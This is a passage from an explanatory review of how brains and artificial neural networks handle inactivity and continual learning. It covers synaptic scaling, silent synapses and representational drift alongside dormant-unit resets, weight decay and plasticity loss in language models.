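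### Synaptic scaling

Silencing mature neurons often strengthens their synapses. Researchers first described this response, called synaptic scaling, in cultured cortical neurons in 1998. They usually silence the neurons with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks electrical impulses, and then measure how strongly a neuron responds to single packets of transmitter. In *Calcineurin Mediates Synaptic Scaling Via Synaptic Trafficking of Ca2+-Permeable AMPA Receptors*, 48 hours of silence raised the average response by 42%, from 19.7 to 28.0 picoamperes. Scaling also works in reverse. When researchers block inhibition, cultured neurons fire more at first, but within two days their synapses weaken and firing returns almost to normal.

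Scaling could restore activity without erasing memories if it multiplied every synapse's strength by the same factor. For example, synapses with strengths of 10 and 30 would become 14 and 42, so the second would still be three times as strong as the first. Uneven scaling could distort stored information. The study with the 42% increase found uniform scaling, but *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* did not.

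Neurons may strengthen their synapses in response to a loss of incoming signals rather than a drop in their own firing rate. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* compared tetrodotoxin with a drug that blocks AMPA receptors. Tetrodotoxin stopped all firing, while the drug reduced it only moderately, yet synaptic responses rose to similar levels, 147% and 143% of normal.

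Larger responses to single packets of neurotransmitter do not guarantee stronger communication between neurons either. In *Homeostatic regulation of spontaneous and evoked synaptic transmission in two steps*, silencing cultured hippocampal neurons increased these responses as usual, but when a sending neuron fired, the signal in the receiving neuron was no larger than before.

Living brains show similar compensation. In 2013 Hengen and colleagues closed one eye in young rats and recorded from the visual cortex. Firing fell over the first two days, then returned to its earlier level while the eye was still closed. Yger and Gilson describe an experiment by Keck and colleagues in which synaptic responses in the visual cortex of adult mice increased about a day after damage to both retinas. Neurons can return to their usual activity without regaining the input they lost, so a recovery in firing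 does not mean that vision has recovered.

The response to inactivity varies with brain region and age. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* reports that blocking activity in the hippocampus of living animals with tetrodotoxin increased excitatory responses in juveniles but not in adults, and increased inhibitory responses in both. None of these increases was proportional across synapses.

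### Idle neurons and silent synapses as a reserve

A neuron that has been quiet may be more likely to take part in new learning, because excitability affects which neurons join an engram. In 2007 Han and colleagues gave some neurons in the mouse amygdala extra CREB, a protein that makes neurons more excitable. After fear training, these neurons were more likely than their neighbours to become part of the memory. The total number of neurons in the memory did not increase, which suggests that neurons compete to join it. In 2014 Yiu and colleagues got a similar result by making neurons more excitable in other ways just before training.

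Inactivity can also raise a neuron's excitability. In *Homeostatic plasticity and burst activity are mediated by hyperpolarization-activated cation currents*, cultured neurons fired more than usual after 48 hours of silence. If the same happens in animals, days of inactivity could improve a neuron's chance of joining the next engram. But recent activity can improve that chance too. In 2016 Rashid and colleagues found that two fear memories formed six hours apart tended to share neurons in the amygdala, while memories formed a day apart did not. The engram experiments raised excitability artificially, so they do not show that the brain recruits neurons because they have been idle.

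Individual synapses may also provide a reserve. A silent synapse has NMDA receptors but few or no AMPA receptors, so it produces almost no response unless something else has already excited the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists had thought such synapses were rare in adults. In *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex*, Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022) expanded brain tissue from four adult mice to see small structures more clearly. About a quarter of the 2,234 synapses they examined in the visual cortex lacked AMPA receptors. These synapses sat on filopodia, thin protrusions without the rounded head of a typical spine.

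Vardalaki and colleagues then released glutamate next to single protrusions in slices of living tissue. All 21 spines responded, but none of the 22 filopodia did. When the researchers removed the magnesium that normally blocks NMDA receptors, the filopodia responded too, which confirmed that they had working receptors.

Next, the researchers repeatedly paired a pulse of glutamate with an impulse in the receiving neuron 10 milliseconds later. Within minutes, filopodia began to respond under normal conditions. Neither the glutamate nor the impulse was enough alone. The same pairing did not change ordinary spines, even when they more than doubled the number of repetitions. Vardalaki suggested to MIT News that silent synapses could therefore store new information while mature ones keep old memories.

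Established synapses were harder to change than silent ones, which resembles consolidating metaplasticity. But the researchers tested only seven spines with the main procedure, and stronger stimulation might have changed them. They also did not test whether learning in a living animal activates silent synapses.

It is also unclear whether disuse creates this reserve of silent synapses. They may be new connections that have never worked, rather than old ones that fell silent. Inactivity might encourage new connections. *Proteins That Promote Filopodia Stability, but Not Number* describes evidence that filopodia grow from existing spines within hours of silencing, perhaps to form new connections.

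### When disuse leads to loss

Whether a neuron survives inactivity can depend more on its own maturity than on the animal's age. In adult rodents, newborn granule cells often die if they fail to join the circuit, while mature granule cells in the same region can survive for months without transmitting anything.

Duration matters too, but it is hard to separate from age. Covering one eye for about two hours temporarily strengthens that eye's contribution to vision in adult humans, according to *The shift in ocular dominance from short-term monocular deprivation*. Months of closure have the opposite effect in kittens. The two cases differ in both age and duration, so comparing them cannot show which one reverses the effect. The cat whose eye stayed closed for a year suggests that age matters even when deprivation is long.

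"Use it or lose it" fits developing circuits and newborn neurons best, especially when more active neurons compete for the same connections. Mature neurons more often compensate for inactivity, and most are not replaced if they die. Mhatre and Moore note that carbon-14 studies found neuronal turnover in the human hippocampus but not in the cortex. Those studies do not show whether the hippocampal neurons that died were the inactive ones.

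## Inactive units in artificial networks and how they are reset

When neurons in the brain fall silent, synaptic scaling often strengthens their remaining inputs. Gradient descent has no such correction, so a silent unit in an artificial network can stay silent for the rest of training. Several algorithms therefore detect inactive units and give them new initial weights.

### Why a silent unit cannot recover by itself

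Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative totals into zero:

$$z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad h = \max(0, z)$$

Here $x_j$ are the inputs, $w_j$ the incoming weights, $b$ a constant that the network also learns, and $h$ the output. Backpropagation gives these slopes for an incoming weight $w_j$ and an outgoing weight $v_k$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = s\,x_j\sum_k v_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = h\,\delta_k$$

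The error signal at unit $k$ in the next layer is $\delta_k$, and $s$ is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative.

Suppose a unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, both weights are 0.5, and $b$ is −3. The total is at most −2, so $s$ and $h$ are zero for every example. All the slopes are zero too, so training on these inputs never changes the unit, and researchers call it dead.

A dead unit can revive if earlier layers change and send it larger inputs, or if random noise moves its weights far enough. Weight decay doesn't revive it, because shrinking $w_j$ and $b$ by the same fraction brings the total closer to zero but leaves it negative.

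Dohare and colleagues counted dead units while training a network on 800 permuted versions of MNIST. With one learning rate, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end. L2 regularisation reduced the loss of plasticity even though the share of dead units kept rising, so dead units cannot be the only cause of that loss.

A unit can also be nearly inactive. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) divide each unit's average activity by its layer's average and call the unit dormant if the result falls below a threshold. If the layer averages 2 and a unit averages 0.1, the unit's score is 0.05, so it is dormant at their usual threshold of 0.1.

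Their experiments suggest that changing targets are a major cause of dormancy. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels during training, the number jumped at each shuffle. Reinforcement learning agents also have changing targets, because they calculate them partly from their own changing predictions. Dormant units accumulated even in agents that trained on a fixed set of recorded experience, but decreased when the targets were fixed as well.

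Removing dormant units during training did not affect an agent's performance, so those units were contributing almost nothing. But a network with many dormant units did worse than a newly initialized one at learning to copy a skilled agent. The two networks differed in all their weights, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the dormant units.

### Continual backpropagation

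The algorithm of Dohare and colleagues, continual backpropagation, doesn't wait for units to die. It replaces the least useful ones at a slow, steady rate. For each unit it keeps a running measure of usefulness:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |v_{ik}|$$

A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.25 scores $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$ on this measure. A unit with an output of 3 and two outgoing weights of 0.01 scores only $3 \times 0.02 = 0.06$. The second unit is more active, but its output has little effect on the next layer.

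After each ordinary training step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates each unit's usefulness and age.
2. It counts the units old enough to replace, multiplies that number by a replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, it picks the least useful of these units, draws new random incoming weights for it, and sets its outgoing weights to zero.
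4. It sets the unit's age and usefulness to zero and subtracts 1 from the total.

With 2,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of $10^{-4}$, the total grows by 0.2 per step, so the algorithm replaces one unit about every five steps. The CIFAR-100 experiment used a rate of $10^{-5}$, which meant one replacement about every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units.

A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it does not initially affect the network's output. Unlike a dead unit, it responds to some inputs, so it can still learn. The slope for an outgoing weight, $h\delta_k$, is no longer always zero, so the outgoing weights change first. Once they are nonzero, error signals reach the incoming weights, and those change too.

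A new unit also starts with a usefulness of zero, which would make it the next one to be reset. The algorithm therefore protects it for a fixed number of steps: 100 in the ImageNet experiment, 1,000 with CIFAR-100 and 10,000 with a simulated robot.

In the ImageNet experiment, ordinary networks ended up near the level of a linear one, while continual backpropagation stayed accurate and beat every other method. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than that of a network fully reset before each task. The larger benefit was speed, since on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy after about ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for the reset network. With CIFAR-100, it eliminated the gap between the continually trained network and one retrained from scratch.

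The third test used a simulated ant-like robot that had to walk on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot walked worse after each change. Even when friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to forgetting, since the robot lost a good way of walking, and partly to loss of plasticity, since it could not learn one again.

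L2 regularisation alone prevented the collapse, but only with a penalty so strong that the robot learned only a mediocre way of walking. Adding continual backpropagation allowed a penalty ten times weaker and gave better results. Dohare and colleagues do not report results for continual backpropagation without L2 regularisation on this problem, because its performance then depended too heavily on its settings. The robot experiments therefore do not show that resets can replace a weight penalty.

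Dohare and colleagues trace the algorithm to methods that automatically generate and test features, starting with Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium in 1959. They compare the algorithm's mix of variation and selection to evolution and trial and error, and do not present it as a copy of neuron turnover.

### Which units, or which weights?

ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, resets every unit whose activity score is below the threshold, so the number of units reset varies from one check to the next. It resets a unit by drawing new incoming weights and setting the outgoing ones to zero. In 17 Atari games, training an agent more often on each piece of experience normally produced more dormant units and worse scores, but agents with ReDo benefited from the extra training. ReDo also beat both weight decay and periodic resets of whole layers at one training update per step of experience.

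Results were different on the robot, where a preliminary comparison by Dohare and colleagues found that ReDo with L2 regularisation did worse than L2 regularisation alone. The robot and Atari tests used different learning algorithms, and the Atari agents kept a large store of past experience, which could help a network recover from a badly chosen reset.

A single threshold for a whole network has another weakness. Ten silent examples in a row are strong evidence of a problem in a unit that normally responds to half of its inputs, since this would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. For a unit that responds to one input in 100, it would happen about 90% of the time. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, therefore compare each unit's silence with its own history and reset it only when the gap is unusually long. They tested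 this method, SNR, against others on four problems. Two of these required networks to memorise random labels. The table gives accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks, mainly on the data the network had just trained on:

| Method | Permuted digits | Random labels, digits | Random labels, photographs | Pairs of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 71% | 11% | 18% | 78% |
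| L2 regularisation | 82% | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Shrink and Perturb | 83% | 92% | 97% | 85% |
| Continual backpropagation | 84% | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| ReDo | 83% | 72% | 98% | 87% |
| SNR | 85% | 97% | 99% | 89% |

Shrink and Perturb combines L2 regularisation with small random changes to every weight. It does not look for inactive units, yet it comes within five percentage points of the best method on every problem. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore does not require carefully choosing which units to reset. The training algorithm also matters. With Adam, continual backpropagation reached only 33% on the randomly labelled photographs, compared with 97% for L2 regularisation.

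Resetting individual weights is gentler than resetting whole units. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, score each weight $w$ by $|w\,g|$, where $g$ is its slope. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01. The version they recommend resets all weights that score below a set fraction of their layer's average.

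The new weights have to be random. Networks that reset weights to zero still lost plasticity, while those that redrew them from the initial distribution did not.

They compared this method with continual backpropagation and ReDo on 1,000 permuted MNIST tasks. With 100 units in each layer, all three worked about equally well. Resetting weights worked better in two situations:

- **Small layers.** With ten units per layer, replacing one discards a tenth of the layer. Replacing a few of its weights disturbs much less.
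- **Layer normalisation.** This common technique rescales the activity of all the units in a layer together. Continual backpropagation lost plasticity in networks that used it, and ReDo was less accurate than weight resets.

The second case matters more in practice because transformers use layer normalisation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, which applies the same design to images, on a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. Resetting weights narrowed the gap with a network trained from scratch but didn't close it. Unit resets did about as well until the last task, when training became unstable. The comparison is slightly biased towards weight resets because they covered the whole network, while unit resets covered only its fully connected layers.

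### Active units that cannot learn

How much a unit can learn depends on the slope of its activation function, which may not be clear from its activity. For a tanh unit with output $h$, which lies between −1 and 1, the slope is $1-h^2$. A unit with outputs near zero has a slope close to 1 and can learn easily, but ReDo may classify it as dormant. A unit stuck at 0.99 looks very active, although its slope is only about 0.02.

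*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces activity in ReDo's score with the size of the gradient that reaches each unit. In plain ReLU networks, a dead unit scores zero on both measures, and resets based on either worked about equally well. The measures diverged in more complex networks, where signals from several branches merge or normalisation rescales them.

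In one such network, which learned to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo missed many units that received little gradient and reset others that were still learning well. Choosing which units to reset by their gradients made the dog walk better, and removing low-gradient units harmed performance less than removing low-activity units. Liu and colleagues also followed 1,000 units with very small gradients through later training, and none recovered.

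This comparison is better evidence that the choice of units matters than any comparison with ordinary training, because both methods reset units in the same way. However, the gradient-based method also resets parameters in the normalisation layers, which improved performance and may account for part of its advantage. Many of the tests also used only three or four runs.

Even units that are active and receive gradients can be redundant. Two units with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same error signal. Their weights then change in the same way, so the units remain identical and the network has effectively lost one of them. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that ordinary gradient descent cannot separate such copies, and extend the proof to a wider range of cases in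 which the individual weights differ but certain sums of them match.

To demonstrate the trap, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network, then widened it with duplicate units. Under ordinary gradient descent, the wide network continued to behave like the small one. Adding noise 1% the size of the gradient to a single training step was enough for the copies to start separating, and dropout also separated them. Exact copies like these are probably rare in ordinary training, however.

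Partial redundancy is more common. If a layer's 100 units all respond with mixtures of the same five patterns, the layer passes on only five independent signals and is said to have low rank. Joudaki and colleagues argue that training on a single task tends to compress a network's features in this way, which may help it generalise on that task but leaves it fewer independent features for learning the next one. Dohare and colleagues found that rank fell as their networks lost plasticity. But dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, even though it left rank, weight size and the share of dead units much the same as in ordinary training. Separating duplicate units is evidently not enough to keep a network plastic.

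No single cause explains all of these results. Farias and Jozefiak cite work by Lyle and colleagues showing that, for any proposed sign of plasticity loss, researchers can construct an experiment in which it indicates the opposite of what is true. Resets may work because they simultaneously restore gradients, make units more varied and replace large weights with small ones.

### Unused features can fade

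The zero slope that prevents a dead unit from recovering can also protect old knowledge. A network that has learned to recognise birds and is now training on trucks may contain units that respond only to feathers. If no truck image activates these units, gradient descent does not change their weights.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which each feature is a vector in a layer's activity space. The vector may involve many units, and its length determines how strongly the layer represents the feature. The paper shows that a feature that is inactive during a new task receives no gradient, so its direction and length stay the same. With weight decay, however, inactive features shrink. If each step shrinks a feature by 0.1%, it keeps 37% of its length after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Weight decay shrinks active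 features too, but training can rebuild them.

Fading does the most harm when features overlap. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer represents feature $i$ with

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature's direction and length, and the sum includes the feature itself. A value of 1 means no interference from other features. Take two features of length 1, with directions 60 degrees apart. Each scores $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. If the first shrinks to half its length, its score falls to 0.5, because the second now drowns out more of its signal.

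Masip and colleagues also followed features in a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. Fading explained most of the forgetting. But these features stayed active throughout, so they faded because later tasks used them differently, not because they fell out of use. The prediction about unused features therefore rests on the mathematics of the simplified model.

Resets can erase old knowledge more abruptly. A unit that matters only to an earlier task may be inactive and receive no gradient during the current one, so all the methods above would classify it as useless. Elastic weight consolidation would protect that unit's weights because the old task depends on them. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think their resets probably make forgetting worse, and Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent it. Both groups suggest measuring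 a unit's usefulness on past tasks as well as the current one.

### Tests on language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) report the longest test on natural text. They trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the word-embedding layer. Each model trained on five billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

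At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese better as training went on. Eventually, every model began to learn it less well. The decline started later in larger models, roughly following

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is more than three times the size of any model in the experiment, and two of the eight models fitted the curve poorly.

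The effects were small, and the largest model's early improvement was little more than 1.5%. But the effects also appeared when the researchers mixed all eight languages from the start, so they did not depend on abrupt changes of task.

The share of dormant units did not consistently track the loss of plasticity. In one layer of a model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units became dormant. A model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity than the larger model, yet its share of dormant units stopped growing after the fifth cycle. The researchers suggest resets as a possible remedy but did not test them.

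Farias and Jozefiak did test resets in a very small transformer. It learned 500 versions of a text by Shakespeare, each with the vocabulary shuffled differently. The table gives the average loss on the last 50 versions, where lower is better:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.01 |
| SNR | 3.02 |
| Continual backpropagation | 2.94 |
| ReDo | 2.81 |
| L2 regularisation | 0.31 |
| L2 regularisation and SNR | 0.26 |
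| L2 regularisation of attention weights only | 0.11 |
| L2 regularisation of attention weights only, and SNR | 0.09 |

Resets alone barely helped because they don't affect a transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The weights in those layers kept growing until attention concentrated on very few tokens. Penalising large attention weights fixed most of the problem. Adding resets then improved results slightly, but the gain was within the variation between runs.

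Resets may matter more in larger models. When Farias and Jozefiak made the network 16 times bigger and trained it on more text, about a third of its units were inactive at any time with L2 regularisation alone. Adding SNR eliminated nearly all of this inactivity and lowered the loss from 0.41 to 0.33, but each method was run only four times.

Evidence from larger models also favours controlling the size of weights. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to four billion weights using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning and other tasks. The usual weight decay is 0.1. After fine-tuning, models trained on 20 tokens per weight did best on reasoning tasks with a weight decay of 1.0. A model trained on 140 tokens per weight did best with 0.3, even though 0.1 had produced the lowest loss before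 fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues measured performance after a single round of fine-tuning, not over a long series of tasks. That performance reflects what a model already knows as well as how readily it learns. Their results still suggest that developers who choose settings only for the lowest initial loss may end up with a less adaptable model. If Masip and colleagues are right, stronger weight decay could also make models lose knowledge that later training does not use.

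### New units and new neurons

Continual backpropagation resembles the turnover of neurons in the adult hippocampus in some ways. Both add new cells or units to a working circuit, and both lose some that contribute little. But the algorithm protects new units and replaces old ones, whereas in rodents new neurons often die and mature ones can survive without transmitting anything.

Dohare and colleagues describe methods that grow the network by adding a new subnetwork for each task. This is closer to neurogenesis in that new units do not have to displace old ones, but the network needs more and more memory. Continual backpropagation keeps the network the same size, so every new unit replaces an old one.

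A freshly reset unit is also somewhat like the silent synapses that Vardalaki and colleagues found in adult mice. It receives signals, but its outgoing connections have no effect until learning strengthens them. However, the silent synapses seem to be a standing reserve that can be used without destroying anything. Resets also differ from the way young neurons mature. GABA inhibits most adult neurons but excites many neurons early in development, whereas a new unit follows the same rules as an old one except for its temporary protection.

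Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues make a more modest biological comparison, between their weight resets and the turnover of synapses. They point out that neurons regularly lose some synapses and grow new ones at about the same rate, and that this turnover affects connections rather than whole cells. This is a closer match because most neurons outside a few regions are never replaced. But it doesn't show that the brain removes its least useful synapses, or that this turnover keeps the brain able to learn.

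Resetting a unit differs from "use it or lose it" in biology. A reset removes what the unit had learned but restores its capacity to learn, whereas disuse in the kittens with one eye closed removed some of their capacity to see. Weight decay is closer to biological disuse because it gradually weakens whatever current training does not maintain. However, it acts at the same rate everywhere and involves none of the competition that determines which eye loses its connections.

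## Differences between brains and artificial networks that affect every comparison

Nearly all the deep-learning methods described so far rely on backpropagation, which computes a gradient for every weight. EWC squares these gradients to estimate each weight's importance, the forgetting method AFEC uses the same estimates, and some reset methods use gradients to find units that have stopped learning. If the brain has nothing like these gradients, the comparisons between all three kinds of method and biology are weaker.

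### Teaching signals

A synapse has access to the activity of the two neurons it connects, and to chemicals such as dopamine that spread widely and reach many synapses at once. A three-factor rule is a simple model of learning from these signals alone. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, use this version:

$$P_{ij} \leftarrow \lambda P_{ij} + \eta\,m\,h_i\,h_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the changeable part of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activities of the two units, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. The number $\lambda$, which is at most 1, lets old changes fade. The modulator $m$ is a single number shared by the whole network.

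Because every weight receives the same $m$, the rule cannot distinguish units that helped from units that did harm. Suppose two units receive the same input, both have an activity of 0.5, and the network's answer is the first unit's activity minus the second's. If the answer is too low, backpropagation strengthens the connection into the first unit and weakens the connection into the second, whereas the three-factor rule changes both by the same amount in the same direction.

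Trial and error can recover the missing information, but slowly. If each unit's activity varies a little at random and the network reinforces whatever variation came before a better result, the average change follows the slope. On any one trial, though, variation in the other units hides each unit's effect. With $N$ equally influential units, the noise is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the signal, so averaging over about $N$ trials brings the noise down to the size of the signal. A network with 4,000 hidden units would need about 4,000 trials for a rough estimate of slopes that backpropagation calculates in one pass.

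Sending errors backwards through random connections, as Lillicrap and colleagues did, works better than this. But their method still delivers a separate error signal to each unit, which a diffuse chemical could not do.

AutoHebb has no such signals while it learns a task. A small control network sets $m$ from the main network's own activity and from whether the last answer was correct. In one test, the network learned the order of eight items from neighbouring pairs only, such as A and B or B and C. It then had to rank items it had never seen together, such as A and C. Levine and colleagues report that AutoHebb outperformed competing models on this test and on several continual learning tasks.

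However, gradient descent had prepared the network for this success by choosing all the fixed weights, the control network, and the sign and size of each connection's plasticity before the test. Levine and colleagues note that an evolutionary search could replace gradient descent at this stage, so evolution might have prepared brains in a similar way. But the human genome's roughly three billion base pairs cannot specify each of the brain's roughly $10^{14}$ synapses separately. The tasks were also far simpler than recognising photographs.

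*Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* raises two objections to a biological version of EWC. It is unclear how a synapse could calculate its importance to earlier tasks, or how it could apply a penalty defined for the whole network. Applying the penalty is the easier problem, because the penalty's slope for each weight depends only on that weight's current value, old value and importance. A synapse that somehow stored its old value and importance could apply the penalty without outside help. Calculating importance is harder, because it depends on how the synapse affects behaviour many connections away.

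### Memories that move between neurons

EWC assumes that a network keeps a skill by keeping the relevant weights close to their earlier values. Recordings from animals suggest that brains are less stable. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, tracked neurons for a month while mice performed a navigation task. The points in the task at which individual neurons were active changed over weeks. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and it occurs with no obvious change in behaviour.

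In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues found drift in a region thought to identify smells. They trained a simple classifier to recognise odours from the neurons' responses on the first day of recording. By day 32 its accuracy was close to chance. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift, which sped up again when the exposure stopped. Giving an odour behavioural significance did not stabilise the responses to it.

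That last result is evidence against the idea that brains protect whatever matters most. It is not decisive, because a neuron's response can change when its excitability or inputs change, even if its own synapses do not.

Drift need not damage a skill if downstream neurons still produce the same output. Suppose a downstream neuron adds up the activity of two others. If their activities move from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, the total is still 4. If they move to 3 and 3, the total rises to 6, and the downstream neuron must reduce its weights by a third to bring the total back to 4.

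Both kinds of change seem to occur. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed long-term recordings from the parietal cortex of mice. Far more of the drift than expected by chance made the animal's position and movement easier to read out, but a significant part steadily degraded any readout with fixed weights.

The readout must therefore keep adjusting to drift. A theoretical network described in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* maintained its performance as its hidden weights drifted, as long as learning continually realigned its output weights. Performance deteriorated when the output weights stayed frozen.

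The way neurons drift may make this adjustment easier. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) compared small changes spread across all neurons with abrupt jumps in a few at a time. An adaptive readout can stay more stable when drift comes in jumps, because the signals from most neurons remain consistent with each other. Drift recorded in the parietal and visual cortex did not fit a random walk with small, normally distributed steps.

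These accounts explain how memory could stay stable despite drift, but they don't support the assumption that individual weights must stay fixed. EWC would resist even harmless drift, and so would a penalty on changes in hidden activity. A method that protected only the final output and let everything before it change would match the recordings most closely.

Synapses may be able to change constantly and still be partly anchored. *A Dynamic Connectome Supports the Emergence of Stable Computational Function* describes a model whose synapses keep changing at random. The model learned a task in 24 simulated hours. After the rewards stopped, it could still perform the task for more than five days, and it began to forget after day six. In another run, the researchers loosely tied each synapse to its value on day four, much as EWC does, and the network remembered the task for all 14 simulated days.

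The purpose of drift, if it has one, is unsettled. *Stability through plasticity* argues that drift can reduce interference from noise and new learning. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes other proposals, including that drift is an unavoidable result of storing new memories over old ones.

Drift also complicates the other two borrowed ideas. Two weeks after learning, fewer of the original neurons may respond even in an animal that remembers well, so a fall in reactivation is evidence of forgetting only if it is larger than the fall in animals that still remember after the same delay. And if neurons change roles over weeks, one that contributes little today may contribute more next month. A rule that discards idle units does not account for that possibility.

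### Gating and replay

Besides protecting synapses, brains use signals from regions such as the prefrontal cortex to alter how other areas process information in different situations. These signals may inhibit much of a circuit during any one task. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, imitated this by switching off a randomly chosen 80% of a network's hidden units for each task. They switched off the same units whenever that task returned.

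A weight between two hidden layers has an effect only when the units at both ends are on. With 20% of units on for each task, each task uses $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of these weights, and any two tasks share 0.16% of the total. Over 100 tasks, however, each weight is used in four tasks on average, so some overwriting is inevitable unless something also protects the weights.

Masse and colleagues tested gating and weight protection separately and together. One test used 100 permuted versions of MNIST. The other divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 100 tasks and made all of them share the same ten outputs. The table gives average accuracy over all 100 tasks at the end:

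| Method | Permuted digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| EWC | 70.8% | 11.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Gating | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| EWC and a task label | 87.3% | 44.4% |
| Synaptic intelligence and a task label | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| EWC and gating | 95.4% | 52.4% |
| Synaptic intelligence and gating | 95.4% | 50.7% |

On ImageNet, EWC adds about one percentage point when used alone but 24 points when added to gating, so testing it alone would understate what weight protection can do. Combining weight protection with gating also holds up over longer sequences. After 500 permuted tasks, synaptic intelligence with gating averaged 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for synaptic intelligence alone.

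The rows with a task label are a control in which an extra input identified the current task but switched nothing off. The label alone accounts for most of the improvement over plain EWC, and gating adds eight more points on each test. Much of the benefit therefore comes from information about which task is in progress. Masse and colleagues supplied this information to their networks, but an animal usually has to work it out for itself.

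Gating may also limit how much a network reuses earlier learning. Zenke and Laborieux think the overlap between tasks allows a gated network to reuse it, but Masse and colleagues doubt that their own version does, because it picks units at random, regardless of which tasks are similar. They suggest that a better system would recognise familiar elements of a new task and switch on the units that already handle them.

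Replay is the other main process that works alongside metaplasticity in the brain. According to an influential theory, the hippocampus learns new experiences quickly and then replays them, mixed with older memories, so that the neocortex can learn them gradually. This resembles joint training more than sequential training because the neocortex receives old and new examples together.

A poor result for a synaptic rule tested alone is therefore weak evidence against the biological process that inspired it. A good result is also hard to credit to a synaptic rule if the rule was tested only in combination with another mechanism. Aguilar and colleagues, for example, report results for SynGAP's mask only alongside a store of old images. Researchers who want to credit a synaptic mechanism need to test all four conditions: neither mechanism, each alone, and both together.

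### Do people forget catastrophically?

Experiments that give people and networks the same tasks support a more limited contrast between the two than the one that often opens papers on continual learning. In those openings, networks forget, while people "seem to have evolved ways to circumvent this problem" (*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*).

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had about 200 adults decide which trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden, success depended on how leafy a tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Participants weren't told these rules. They had 400 training trials with feedback, then a test without feedback in which the gardens alternated at random.

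People who trained for 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test than people who trained with the gardens mixed. They did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although their training had included only one such change. The mixed group was more likely to apply one compromise rule to both gardens.

Artificial networks showed the opposite pattern. They quickly mastered both gardens with mixed training, but their accuracy fell to chance after every switch when they were trained in blocks.

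The networks started untrained, while the adults had seen trees all their lives. Flesch and colleagues gave a network some of this background by first training it to compress and reconstruct unlabelled pictures of trees. It then forgot less, though still more than people did. Among the human participants, those who already tended to sort trees by leaves and branches gained the most from training in blocks. So some of the human advantage may come from earlier knowledge rather than from better protection of synapses.

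Training in blocks no longer led to higher test scores when success depended on a combination of leaves and branches that is hard to put into words.

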